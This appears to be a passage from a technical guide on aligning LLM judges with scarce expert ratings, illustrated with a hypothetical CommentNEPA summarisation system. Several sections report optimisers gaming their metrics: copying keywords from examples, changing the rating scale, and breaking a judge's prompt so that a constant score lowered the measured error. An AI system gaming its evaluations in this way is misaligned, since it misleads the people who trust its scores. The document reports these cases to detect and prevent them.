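Random samples contain many summaries on which the critic is already right, and these teach it little. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, therefore chose outputs on which the judge's rating was unstable. They needed a judge for a health-coaching chatbot, and experts in health coaching were expensive. For each output x, they calculated

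uncertainty(x) = variance of the ratings at four temperatures + variance of the ratings over five rewordings of the input

If a summary gets ratings of 8, 8, 7 and 9 at the four temperatures, and 8, 5, 9, 6 and 7 for the five rewordings, the variances are 0.5 and 2, and its uncertainty is their sum, 2.5. The program also clustered outputs by content and favoured a sample that covered the clusters evenly. After people labelled each batch, one model call described where the judge had gone wrong and another rewrote the judge's prompt.

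With this method, the judge's error fell substantially after people labelled 16 per cent of the training examples. Random sampling and a density-based method needed 32 to 50 per cent to do as well. The experiments used models from 2024. The published pseudocode generates the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the paper's text. If the experiments used this pseudocode, the gain came from covering the clusters. *Data-Efficient Automatic Prompt Optimization for Memory-Enhanced Conversational Agents* (2025) uses similar sampling in a setting closer to concurrent optimisation, where human feedback aligns an evaluator while a model optimises the prompts of all the agents in a system.

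One weakness of uncertainty sampling is that it can miss a critic's consistent errors. If a critic wrongly gives an 8 to every summary that opens with a biography, those ratings have no variance, so the expert never sees the summaries unless the sampling method also selects for variety.

The other weakness is that some uncertainty reflects real disagreement among experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two:

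total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + what one more expert label would reveal about their views

Suppose ten experts have rated a summary, and five gave it a 5 and five gave it a 9. Nobody has rated a second summary, but the critic predicts the same split for it. Total uncertainty is about equal for both, but an eleventh rating of the first would change little, while a rating of the second could show that the critic's prediction is wrong.

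Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Having experts label the 10% of pairs where labels could reveal the most reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels reduced error by 14.3 units, which was not clearly worse. This simpler rule suits CommentNEPA if the program counts ratings by kind of letter. If the expert has rated 60 summaries of letters about solar plants and two about nuclear plants, the next summary to rate should probably be of a letter about a nuclear plant.

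Asking the critic how confident it is doesn't help. In another of Lail's tests, a current model predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, and 15 when the description was informative enough for almost exact predictions. As an alternative, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes training a small model on past mistakes to predict new ones. Such a model could learn that mistakes are more likely when confidence is high, but it needs enough labelled mistakes to learn from.

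It is still uncertain whether careful selection is worth the effort. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection methods for labelling hate speech on TikTok, with both human and model labellers, and none reliably beat random sampling. The study used the labels to train classifiers rather than to optimise a judge's prompt, so the result may not carry over to CommentNEPA. Still, it suggests that a team should compare its selection method with random sampling before relying on it.

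### Choosing summaries on which two critics disagree

Another way to find hard cases is to compare the critic's judgements with those of a second critic, preferably a different model. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge 3,000 answers, and the two agreed on 91.6 per cent. One author then labelled all 252 answers on which they disagreed, and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict.

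The person sided with DeepSeek in about three-fifths of the cases where the judges disagreed. With agreements and disagreements between the judges weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek agreed with the person on 91.4 per cent of all verdicts. These figures imply that it agreed with the person on about 94 per cent of the answers where the judges agreed. Without weighting, the 504 labels would have put its overall agreement with the person at about 77 per cent, because disagreements between the judges made up half the labels but only a twelfth of the answers.

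The same figures show that a review of disagreements alone would miss most of DeepSeek's errors. DeepSeek made roughly 100 errors among the 252 answers on which the judges disagreed, and roughly 160 among the 2,748 on which they agreed, where both judges made the same error. Disagreements are still a good place to find errors quickly, since about 40 per cent of them contained one, compared with 6 per cent of the agreements.

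### When to revise the critic

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, built a framework for repeatedly revising a judge's prompt while the judge is in use. A controller decides when to revise the prompt, and a dispatcher chooses which optimisation method or sequence of methods to run. A sample selector picks the rated examples, and an optimiser writes the new prompt.

The test data were 600 online shopping conversations in German and English. People had rated them from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict the average of the three ratings. In each run, 500 conversation turns arrived one at a time. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, and the larger GPT-5.4 helped write new prompts. By default, the controller revised the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so each interval was about 1.5 times as long as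 the one before.

To imitate drift, they abruptly changed the mix of high and low human ratings after item 214. They used three types of change, with three streams of each. The table shows results for one type, Low-First. Each figure is the judge's median error in rating points. The figure in brackets is the reduction in error compared with an unrevised prompt, so a negative number means revision made the judge worse.

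| Judge and method | Items 164–214, before the shift | Items 215–265, just after it | Items 266–417, after one update | Items 418–500, after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rewritten rubric, "Rubric(M)" | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.69 (11%) | 0.52 (25%) |
| GPT, GEPA followed by a search for examples | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (26%) | 0.51 (27%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (adds rules and examples in steps) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.52 (46%) | 0.47 (51%) |
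| Gemma, search for examples only | 0.56 (40%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.57 (34%) | 0.54 (32%) |

Rubric(M) was among the best methods before the shift and among the worst just after it, and it recovered only partly. Searching for examples alone gained less at first but lost almost nothing after the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rewritten rubric had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, though they did not test this. The damage depended on the kind of shift. In a second type of stream, called Easy, Rubric(M)'s advantage over the unrevised prompt grew from 1 to 27 per cent after the shift.

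In the third type, called Split, Rubric(M)'s error rose from 0.36 before the shift to 1.10 just after it. The next update seemed to raise it further, to 1.33, more than twice the unrevised prompt's error. The sample selector is a likely cause. By default, it supplied the latest ratings for writing new prompts but the previous batch for testing them. At item 265, half of the latest batch came from after the shift, but the test batch, items 96 to 163, came entirely from before it. The optimiser therefore chose the new prompt that best suited conversations that were no longer typical. At item 417, half of the test batch came from after the shift, and the error fell to 0.44.

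No method was best for both judges, GPT and Gemma. Among the 23 setups screened, only two versions of the rubric method offered a good trade-off between error and computation with both. A developer would have to run a similar comparison on their own critic.

### Revising when the error rises

The controller can also track recent errors and start a revision when they get too large. Kleinkop and colleagues tried this with the GPT judge on the Low-First streams. The controller averaged the errors on the last 20 or 50 rated items and revised the prompt if the average reached 0.4 or 0.6. After each revision it discarded those errors, so it needed another 20 or 50 ratings before it could revise the prompt again.

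With a 20-item window and a threshold of 0.4, GEPA's overall error was 0.49, versus 0.59 with scheduled updates. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.55 for what seems to be the same scheduled setup, which would reduce the advantage from 0.10 to 0.06. The same settings lowered Rubric(M)'s error from 0.53 to 0.47. Seven of the eight combinations tested did at least as well as the schedule.

This result is stronger evidence for revising the prompt often than for using the judge's error to decide when to revise it. The judge's average error was above 0.4 for much of each run, so this controller revised the prompt more often than any other setting did. A fair test of the trigger would compare it with a schedule with the same number of updates.

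The experiment also had only three runs per setup on each type of stream, and all the data came from one benchmark. It assumed unusually good feedback, since a human rating arrived immediately for every item and was treated as correct. In CommentNEPA, with five expert ratings for every 100 letters, a window of 20 ratings would cover 400 letters. The critic could misjudge several hundred summaries before the window filled.

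A trigger in CommentNEPA should also use only the random ratings. If the window included hard cases, the program might revise the critic just because that week's cases were harder than usual.

Some problems don't need new expert ratings. When judges stop agreeing about an existing criterion, GrowLoop, Lin and colleagues' system for judging conversation, rewrites the criterion's description using the human ratings it already has. It collects new human ratings only when the existing criteria don't fully cover a recurring failure. For CommentNEPA, this would mean rewording the instruction about biographies if two critics applied it differently, but going back to the expert if summaries started inventing deadlines and no criterion mentioned deadlines.

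### Which past ratings to use

Using every rating brings in outdated ones, but using only the newest may leave too few. The same trade-off applies to the task prompts' old losses. PromptOps has a second sample selector that uses all the ratings so far. It would have included some ratings from after the shift in the test at item 265, but also many more old ones.

Whether to keep old ratings depends on the reason for the drift. If the expert's criteria have changed, old ratings that conflict with the new criteria should be discarded, or the expert should rate those summaries again. If only the letters have changed, the old ratings are still correct, and keeping some of them helps to prevent a new prompt from improving results on nuclear letters while worsening them on solar ones.

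Lin and colleagues used only ratings on which all three experts agreed, from 50 conversations with four responses each. Any disagreement between the judge and the experts then pointed to a fault in the judge's criteria rather than a difference of opinion. An agency with one busy expert can't realistically triple its ratings, but it could leave out summaries that the expert marks as close calls.

Sources also differ on the right mix of high and low ratings. In *InstaJudge*, Jang and Silavong (2025) select past ratings as examples for the judge, using a method designed to preserve the distribution of the full set. The documentation for MLflow, an open-source tool for developing AI systems, instead recommends that at least 30 per cent of the examples be positive and at least 30 per cent negative (*Judge Alignment*, undated). If only 5 per cent of summaries are poor, a representative sample of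 20 would contain one, which is hardly enough to show the critic what a poor summary looks like. A balanced sample would include more, but may lead the critic to expect poor summaries too often. A reasonable compromise is to write the new prompt from a balanced set and compare candidate prompts on a random one.

### How Dropbox kept its optimiser under control

The chat agent in Dropbox's Dash relies on search, and a separate judge rates how relevant a document is to a query on a scale of 1 to 5. In *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, Wang and Meyerzon (2026) describe moving this judge from OpenAI's o3 to gpt-oss-120b, which is much cheaper to run. The prompt written for o3 worked less well on the new model, so they used GEPA to revise it.

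For each document the judge misrated, GEPA received the size and direction of the error, the human rater's explanation and the judge's own reasoning. The average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 to 4.86. Wang and Meyerzon do not say whether these figures come from examples the optimiser had not used.

Early versions of the optimiser overfitted. They copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the examples into the judge's prompt, which raised the score on those examples but not on others. They also sometimes changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The team added instructions to write general rules and not to copy from the examples or change the scale.

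The equivalent mistake in CommentNEPA would be a critic prompt that says to deduct points whenever a summary names the Hawaiian official. That instruction would fix the one rating that prompted it but wouldn't help with the next letter. Raab and colleagues' prompt writer can't make this mistake because it isn't given the ratings, but any version that was given them would need similar safeguards. A program can check for copied names and an altered scale without using a model.

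Lin and colleagues test for the same fault directly. They remove the example that led to an edit, and keep the edit only if it also corrects other disagreements of the same kind. They also require a deletion for every addition to the criteria and cap the total length, which guards against the overlong instructions that seem to have hurt Darshan and Divekar's judge.

Dropbox was more cautious with the o3 judge, which several other systems already relied on. When the judge's rating was far from the human rating, a person wrote a short explanation, and the team turned it into a one-line instruction, such as deducting at least one point from documents more than a year old unless they are clearly evergreen. The optimiser could only choose which of these instructions to include and how to combine them. This approach would suit CommentNEPA well because an expert could read each instruction and object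 to it. One instruction might be to deduct two points for biographical details unless they explain the request.

A third test, with the much smaller gemma-3-12b, shows why a team should look at more than one number. Optimisation cut the error from 46.9 to 17.3, but it also cut the number of responses that the program could not read from 358 to 9, out of 856. Each unreadable response counted as completely wrong. If that meant an error of 100, the average error on readable responses rose from about 9 to about 16. The readable responses after optimisation cover many documents for which the first prompt gave no readable rating, and these may have been harder. Even so, most of the apparent improvement in judgement probably came from better formatting.

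### What a new critic prompt must pass

The best of several candidates usually looks better than it is, for the same reason that a critic overrates the draft it selects. PromptOps's rubric method compares 13 prompts, including the current one, and its Rubric(M) version uses 16 examples to do this. If all 13 were equally good and each measured average had an independent random error of 0.15 points, the winner would appear about 0.25 points better than it is. Its score on those 16 examples is therefore poor evidence that it beats the current prompt. A final comparison needs a held-out set of expert ratings, meaning ratings that were not used to write or choose the candidates.

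Zhen and colleagues saw the judge's error rise again in later rounds of some experiments, as the prompts overfitted the labelled examples. They stopped after about five of the 15 rounds. To tell when to stop, a team needs some ratings that the optimiser hasn't seen. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluation tools rarely separate the examples for tuning a judge from those for testing it.

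MLflow implements the whole process. A developer writes instructions for a judge and runs it on at least ten recorded outputs (traces). People then rate the same outputs by the same criterion. An optimiser compares the two sets of ratings and produces a revised judge, which the developer can register for use. The default optimiser, MemAlign, stores what it learns from human feedback in two kinds of memory. GEPA and SIMBA are also available. Databricks' *Align judges with humans*, a guide to the same feature on a commercial platform, lists SIMBA as the default and recommends 50 to 100 traces.

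Both guides include code that tests the revision by counting how often the original and revised judges exactly match the human rating. The developer has to keep the test examples separate from the ones used for the revision. With ten test examples, one extra match raises the score by ten percentage points. Exact matching also penalises "good" in place of "excellent" as much as "poor" in place of "excellent".

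The MLflow interface shows reviewers any existing ratings from the judge before they add their own. A reviewer who has just seen an 8 may be less likely to give a 5. When the goal is to measure agreement, the expert should rate first, as the labeller in *Damage Predicts Recovery* did.

The vendors cite no study for their improvement figures, and their two guides word them differently. MLflow claims 30 to 50 per cent fewer false positives and false negatives, while Databricks claims 30 to 50 per cent better agreement with people. For a judge that already agrees with people 80 per cent of the time, MLflow's claim would mean 86 to 90 per cent agreement, while Databricks' would mean at least 104 per cent, which is impossible. Neither figure is a good basis for predicting how much CommentNEPA's critic would improve.

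### A weekly budget of 50 ratings

At five minutes each, 50 ratings would take the expert a little over four hours. One way to divide them is as follows.

| Purpose | Ratings | How the program chooses the summaries | When the optimiser may use the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 20 | At random from all first drafts | After the program has recorded the week's agreement |
| Hard cases | 20 | By the rules below | Immediately |
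| Held-out set | 10 | At random from all first drafts | Not while they are in the set |

The 20 random checks are enough for Arawjo's statistics package, which reports no results from fewer than 15 human labels. This cut-off is only loosely based on his simulations, but it is a sensible guide.

Of the 20 hard cases, eight could be the summaries on which the critic and a second model disagree most. Another six could be summaries that scored 9 or 10 after several rounds of self-critique, where overrating is especially likely. The last six could come from the kinds of letters with the fewest expert ratings. The program should record why it chose each case, so that nobody mistakes these ratings for a random sample.

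Suppose the gap between the critic's and the expert's scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across summaries. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.34 for 20 random checks and 0.17 for the previous four weeks' 80 checks. The difference between these averages has a standard error of about 0.38. If the program calls for a revision when the difference exceeds 0.75, it will raise a false alarm in about one week in 20. It will detect a sudden one-point shift in the first week about three times in four, but a half-point shift only about one time in four. The program should also track the squared error, because overratings and underratings can cancel out in the average.

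Suppose the critic has averaged 0.2 points above the expert for a month, and this week it averages 1.2 points above. The difference is large enough to justify revising the critic. The optimiser writes several new critic prompts from the hard cases and random checks, using older ratings where the expert's standard hasn't changed. The program picks the one that performs best on those ratings, then compares it with the current critic on the held-out set.

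After four weeks that set has 40 ratings, but only the ten from this week are sure to reflect the change. PromptOps seems to have had a worse form of this problem at item 265. The new prompt therefore needs a lower error on the ten latest ratings without doing clearly worse on the other 30. Ten ratings are weak evidence, so the developers should treat the new prompt as provisional and keep the old one.

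The next week's 20 random checks provide a better test. Both critics can rate the same 20 summaries before the optimiser sees the expert's ratings, so the comparison takes 20 extra model calls and no extra time from the expert. If the new critic's ratings aren't closer to the expert's, the program can go back to the old critic.

The held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each decision based on it favours prompts that happen to suit those summaries. The program could release its ratings to the optimiser after about two months and replace them with new ones.

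These proportions suit a system that has been running for a while. In the first two weeks after launch, choosing all 50 summaries at random and holding back 20 each week would be better, since nobody yet knows how good the critic is or where its errors lie. If the expert has time for only 15 ratings a week, all 15 should be random. Using some on hard cases would leave too few to measure agreement, and the random ratings can still be used to correct the critic afterwards.

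## How to evaluate the pair

Recalibrating the critic can bring its ratings closer to the expert's without improving the summaries, and the summaries can improve even as the critic gets worse. Evaluating the pair therefore requires three measurements.

| Measurement | What the expert rates | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | Outputs of the old and new task models, without knowing which is which | Whether the work has improved |
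| Critic's agreement on a fixed set | One set of outputs, which every version of the critic also rates | Whether the critic has improved |
| Critic's agreement on current outputs | A random sample of the latest outputs | Whether the critic can judge what the task model now writes |

Gao and colleagues evaluated DUET by measuring task quality and the critic's agreement with reference evaluators, used in place of experts, on a fixed set. The critic rated the same held-out pairs before and after optimisation. Those pairs are not a random sample of the final task agent's work, so agreement on them doesn't measure how well the final critic would judge that agent's outputs. Cooper's fixed critic illustrates the risk, since it did well on a benchmark beforehand but then gave near-perfect rewards to a failing task model.

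### What each measure of agreement hides

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the critic's rating and the expert's. If the expert gives three summaries a 5, a 7 and a 9, and the critic gives them an 8, a 7 and a 7, the gaps are 3, 0 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1.67 points. It is easy to interpret, but as with squared error, a critic can do well on it by giving everything a middling rating.

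In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes an optimiser that accidentally lowered the measured error of a code-quality judge by breaking its prompt. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge responded with prose that contained no ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the broken prompt. Counting unreadable responses would have exposed the fault. A more general safeguard is to calculate the error of a critic that gives every output the same rating, and to require the real critic to beat it by a clear margin.

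Mean absolute error also does not show the direction of the gaps. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge that scores answers 0, 0.5 or 1. After an optimiser added examples from 20 human-rated samples to the judge's prompt, its alignment with people, a score calculated from the absolute gaps, rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the other ten samples. The overall score alone would not have shown that the judge still had a bias of −0.08 on completeness, compared with −0.12 before.

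Rank correlation measures how closely the critic's ranking of the outputs matches the expert's. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It exposes a critic that gives everything a 3, but not one that is consistently harsh or lenient. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models judge the conciseness of legal reasoning about human rights cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Their rank correlations with the human consensus were similar, between 0.23 and 0.28, but their average scores differed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the texts 0.54 points lower than people did, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.44 points higher, and GPT-5.5 was almost level. CommentNEPA's self-critique loop would stop much earlier with the lenient judge than with the harsh one.

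A high correlation can also hide poor choices between drafts of the same letter, as in Landesberg's main experiment. A small pilot, in which one model wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, was closer to the self-critique loop. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated at 0.70 with a stronger judge's across all the answers, but at only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its ratings achieved 2 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have, though this figure is very rough because there were only 24 prompts.

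For pass-or-fail judgements, the simplest measure is the share on which critic and expert agree. If nearly everything passes, this share is high even for a critic that never looks for faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the critic and the expert each judge 100 summaries. Both pass 95 and both fail one, and each fails two that the other passes. They agree on 96 per cent. But each passes 97 per cent, so they would agree on about 94 per cent by chance, and kappa is only 0.31. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the critic caught only one of the three summaries that the expert failed. It is also unstable, since catching one more of the three would have raised it to 0.56.

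Real studies show the same gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. The human annotators in the legal study agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a step of reasoning was present, but their kappa was only 0.14. One of the medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two raters. In four of the datasets it examines, fewer than 14 per cent of labels were positive, and human coders agreed more than 85 per cent of the time, but alpha was below 0.45.

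Kappa combines two errors that matter differently to an agency: passing a poor summary and failing a good one. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports them separately for a model that critiques its own mathematics. One version recognised 98.8 per cent of correct answers, but mainly because it approved almost everything. With rewards for accurate critiques, the model caught 57.3 per cent of wrong steps, up from 31.6 per cent. The paper's combined scores imply that the model's accuracy on correct steps fell from about 87 to 82 per cent, a loss that many users would accept.

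Pairwise agreement measures how often the critic prefers the same output as the expert. In DUET, the critic rates each output separately and scores 1 for the right order, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong order. The total doesn't show how often the critic ties. A critic that ties on 60 of 100 pairs and gets 35 of the other 40 right scores 65 per cent, the same as a critic that never ties and gets 65 right. The first critic is right on 88 per cent of the pairs it doesn't tie, so adding another method to break its ties could make it much more useful. The score also depends on the choice of pairs, since a good output and a terrible one are easy to tell apart.

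For CommentNEPA, a reasonable minimum would be to report the signed average gap, the mean absolute error compared with that of always giving the same rating, the correlation among drafts of the same letter, and the share of poor summaries that the critic fails.

### Agreement among experts as the benchmark

Whether a kappa of 0.6 is good depends on how well experts agree with each other. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), human judges of chatbot answers agreed with each other 82.7 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.478. The best of four model judges, Qwen 3, agreed with people 71.9 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.426. The model was therefore 11 points behind people on raw agreement but almost level on alpha. Neither humans nor models came near the usual threshold of 0.8, so requiring a critic to reach 0.8 on this task would demand more consistency than people have.

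The critic's agreement with individual experts should be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same work as its model judges did. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined label, while pairs of experts had kappas between 0.82 and 0.91. But a combined label is easier to match than one expert's because it contains less random error, so it is fairer to compare the judge with each expert individually. Those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, still broadly similar to the agreement between experts.

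For the same reason, a critic can agree with an expert more closely than another expert does. Suppose the ratings of two equally reliable experts have a correlation of 0.64. If their errors are independent, a critic that predicted the average expert perfectly would have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.80, with either of them. That is the highest correlation a critic could reach, so one at 0.78 would have almost no room to improve on this measure.

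Low agreement among experts also makes the benchmark too easy. The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had no training or practice round and never discussed their differences, and the paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably agree more. Matching such coders is therefore weak evidence of a critic's quality. To set a stricter benchmark, an agency could have two experts discuss a few examples and then rate the same 40 summaries. If the critic is supposed to follow one expert, the benchmark is that expert's agreement with their own earlier ratings. The expert could measure this by re-rating 40 summaries a month later.

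### Old and new task models, old and new critics

While the system runs, the program records the old critic's ratings of the old task model's outputs, and later the new critic's ratings of the new task model's outputs. Suppose the average rating rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but experts who rate both sets of outputs find a rise from 0.60 to only 0.65.

A crossed test can show where the other 0.15 came from. The developers keep both versions of each prompt, run the old and new task prompts on the same letters, and have both critics and the experts rate all the outputs. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

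| Rater | Old task model | New task model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| New critic | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Experts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The new critic rates the same outputs 0.12 higher than the old critic does, so 0.12 of the apparent 0.20 gain comes from greater leniency. The other 0.08 comes from changes in the outputs, and the experts confirm 0.05 of it. The remaining 0.03 could be over-optimisation.

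The same recorded averages could have another cause. Suppose the new critic gave the old outputs 0.60, and the old critic also gave the new outputs 0.60. The gain would then appear only when the new critic rated the new outputs. Either the new critic has learned to detect an improvement that the old one missed, or the two prompts have converged on the same mistake. Only the experts' ratings can distinguish these explanations, and a gain of 0.05 in those ratings would point mostly to a shared mistake.

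Comparing average scores isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The developers should also calculate each critic's agreement with the experts separately for the old and the new outputs. If the new critic's correlation with the experts is 0.7 on old outputs and 0.4 on new ones, it is less reliable on the outputs that now matter, even if its average score is right. With 100 letters, the test takes 400 critic calls and 200 expert ratings, which would take one expert about 17 hours.

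Some published work includes part of this test, with other models in place of experts. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide the search for prompts and to score the results, which might have favoured its method, PDO. To check, it had judges from other model families rescore the stored outputs of ten PDO prompts and ten from a rival method. PDO led 4.68 to 4.50 under the original judge and stayed ahead under every other judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* replaced its usual judge with GPT-4.1 and rescored the same responses. The task model trained with a changing critic still scored 3.4 to 13 points higher on four benchmarks than one trained against fixed rubrics from a much larger model.

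These checks make it unlikely that the gains were specific to one judge. They can't rule out an error that all the judges share, and neither check compared the old and new critics with experts on the same outputs.

### Correcting many critic ratings with a few expert ratings

Experts rarely have time to rate every output in a test. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many ratings from a model with a few from people. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts it with the usual effort to build a better judge, since it accepts that the judge is biased and subtracts the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

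estimated quality = critic's average rating − average of (critic's rating − expert's rating) on the checked outputs

Suppose the new critic gives 1,000 outputs an average rating of 0.80. An expert rates a random 50 of them, and the critic's ratings for those 50 are on average 0.12 higher than the expert's. The estimated average quality of all 1,000 outputs is then 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The estimate is uncertain because both averages come from samples. If the critic's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gaps between critic and expert do too, then

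standard error = √(0.2²/1,000 + 0.2²/50) = 0.029

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.62 to 0.74. It excludes the critic's own figure of 0.80 and includes the 0.65 from the crossed test. About 95 per cent of the variance comes from the 50 expert checks, so rating another 9,000 outputs with the critic would hardly narrow the interval.

The critic's contribution can be small. If the expert's ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 50 ratings alone would give an interval of ±0.055, slightly narrower than the ±0.057 from the combined method. If the critic were more accurate and the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval would be ±0.030, and matching it without the critic would take about 167 expert ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* also finds that a corrected estimate can beat one from human ratings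 alone if the judge is accurate enough.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the critic's ratings a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. Arawjo explains that the weight is near 0 if the critic adds nothing, so with a large enough sample the method does no worse than using the human ratings alone. This may not hold with very few ratings, so his software sets a minimum of 15. He also simulated about 3.7 million comparisons with no true difference. The corrected tests gave false alarms at about the intended rate, even when the judge had several biases at once, while ordinary tests on uncorrected ratings reported differences that did not exist.

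Experts have to check a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. If they checked January's summaries and the task prompt has changed since, the 0.12 may no longer apply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes an estimator that remains unbiased when the checked outputs differ from the rest, but only under an assumption about the judge. A developer who optimises the task and critic together would have to verify this assumption, because the task model may be learning to exploit the critic's errors. The expert ratings also have to be held out, as they are when testing a new critic prompt.

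Estimating an improvement requires separate corrections for the old and new task models. With 50 checks on each and the same standard deviations, the interval for the difference is ±0.08, too wide to establish a gain of 0.05. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 140 checks on each, or 23 hours of an expert's time. Fewer checks would be needed if the expert rated both models' summaries of the same letters, because differences between easy and hard letters would largely cancel out.

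### Whether the written critique is right and useful

None of these measures covers the critic's explanation, which the task model acts on and the expert audits. A test of written critiques has to check whether the flaws they name are real, whether they miss important flaws, and whether acting on the critiques improves the work.

OpenAI's evaluation of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code, is an early example of such testing. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, invented a bug or raised a trivial complaint.

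Planting a known bug made the contractors' judgements more consistent, because they agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. The separate scores showed that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs.

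But in another experiment, critiques from an early version of the model did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem. People can prefer a critique that doesn't improve their decisions. The model is long out of date, so its scores matter less now than the design of the tests.

Current tests use models for much of the checking. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers of scientific papers, breaks each review into individual flaws. A model then checks each flaw against the paper and labels it critical (weight 2) or minor (weight 1). Suppose a summary in CommentNEPA has one critical flaw and two minor ones, and the critique names the critical flaw, one minor flaw and one flaw that doesn't exist. Two of its three claims are correct, and the flaws it found make up 3 of the total weight of 4.

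*EnGRICH* (2026) instead compares critiques with reference critiques using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the critique's points match the reference and most of the reference's points appear in the critique. This applies a human standard of what matters, but it penalises a critique for noting a real flaw that the reference omits. For CommentNEPA, checking each claim against the letter would catch invented flaws, but a reference critique would be needed for flaws like including the correspondent's biography, which is accurate but unwanted.

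*EnGRICH* also tests whether critiques lead to better answers to mathematics, programming and general requests. The test compares answering directly with a procedure that generates several answers, selects among them and edits the result, so some of the procedure's benefit may come from having several answers to choose from. A stricter control would give the task model the same number of attempts and an instruction to improve its work, but no critique. In the experiments on GPT-3, such an instruction did almost as well as a trained critic.

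The test should include outputs that are already good, because bad advice can ruin them. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem, then changed its answer to 7 after a reviewing model rejected it with a confident but false argument. In another example, the reviewer supported a wrong answer about bishops on a chessboard with a formula it never justified. These cases were chosen for clarity, so they don't indicate how often such errors happen.

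A false critique can still score well on most criteria when it is graded by its text. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* has a model grade critiques for being specific, actionable, faithful to the text, constructive and focused on the most important problems. The false geometry argument was specific and easy to act on, and only the faithfulness check could have lowered its score. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) offers a way to find out which qualities matter. It starts with good human critiques of video captions and has models spoil them in one respect at a time, making them inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive. Comparing the captions revised using each version then shows the effect of each flaw.

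An agency could combine these ideas in a test with 60 summaries, of which 20 contain a planted misstatement, 20 contain an unwanted biography and 20 are good. The task model would revise each summary twice, once with the critique and once with only an instruction to improve it. An expert would rate the original and both revisions without knowing which was which. The 180 ratings would take 15 hours.

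### CommentNEPA's results

CommentNEPA has four stages. First, it summarises each letter. Second, it extracts the letter's concerns with supporting quotes, and the program checks that every quote appears in the letter, allowing for small differences in wording. Third, it sorts the concerns into categories that experts call bins, such as "terrestrial ecology". For this stage, the model is given the experts' written guidance on what belongs in each bin. Finally, it summarises each bin with citations to the letters.

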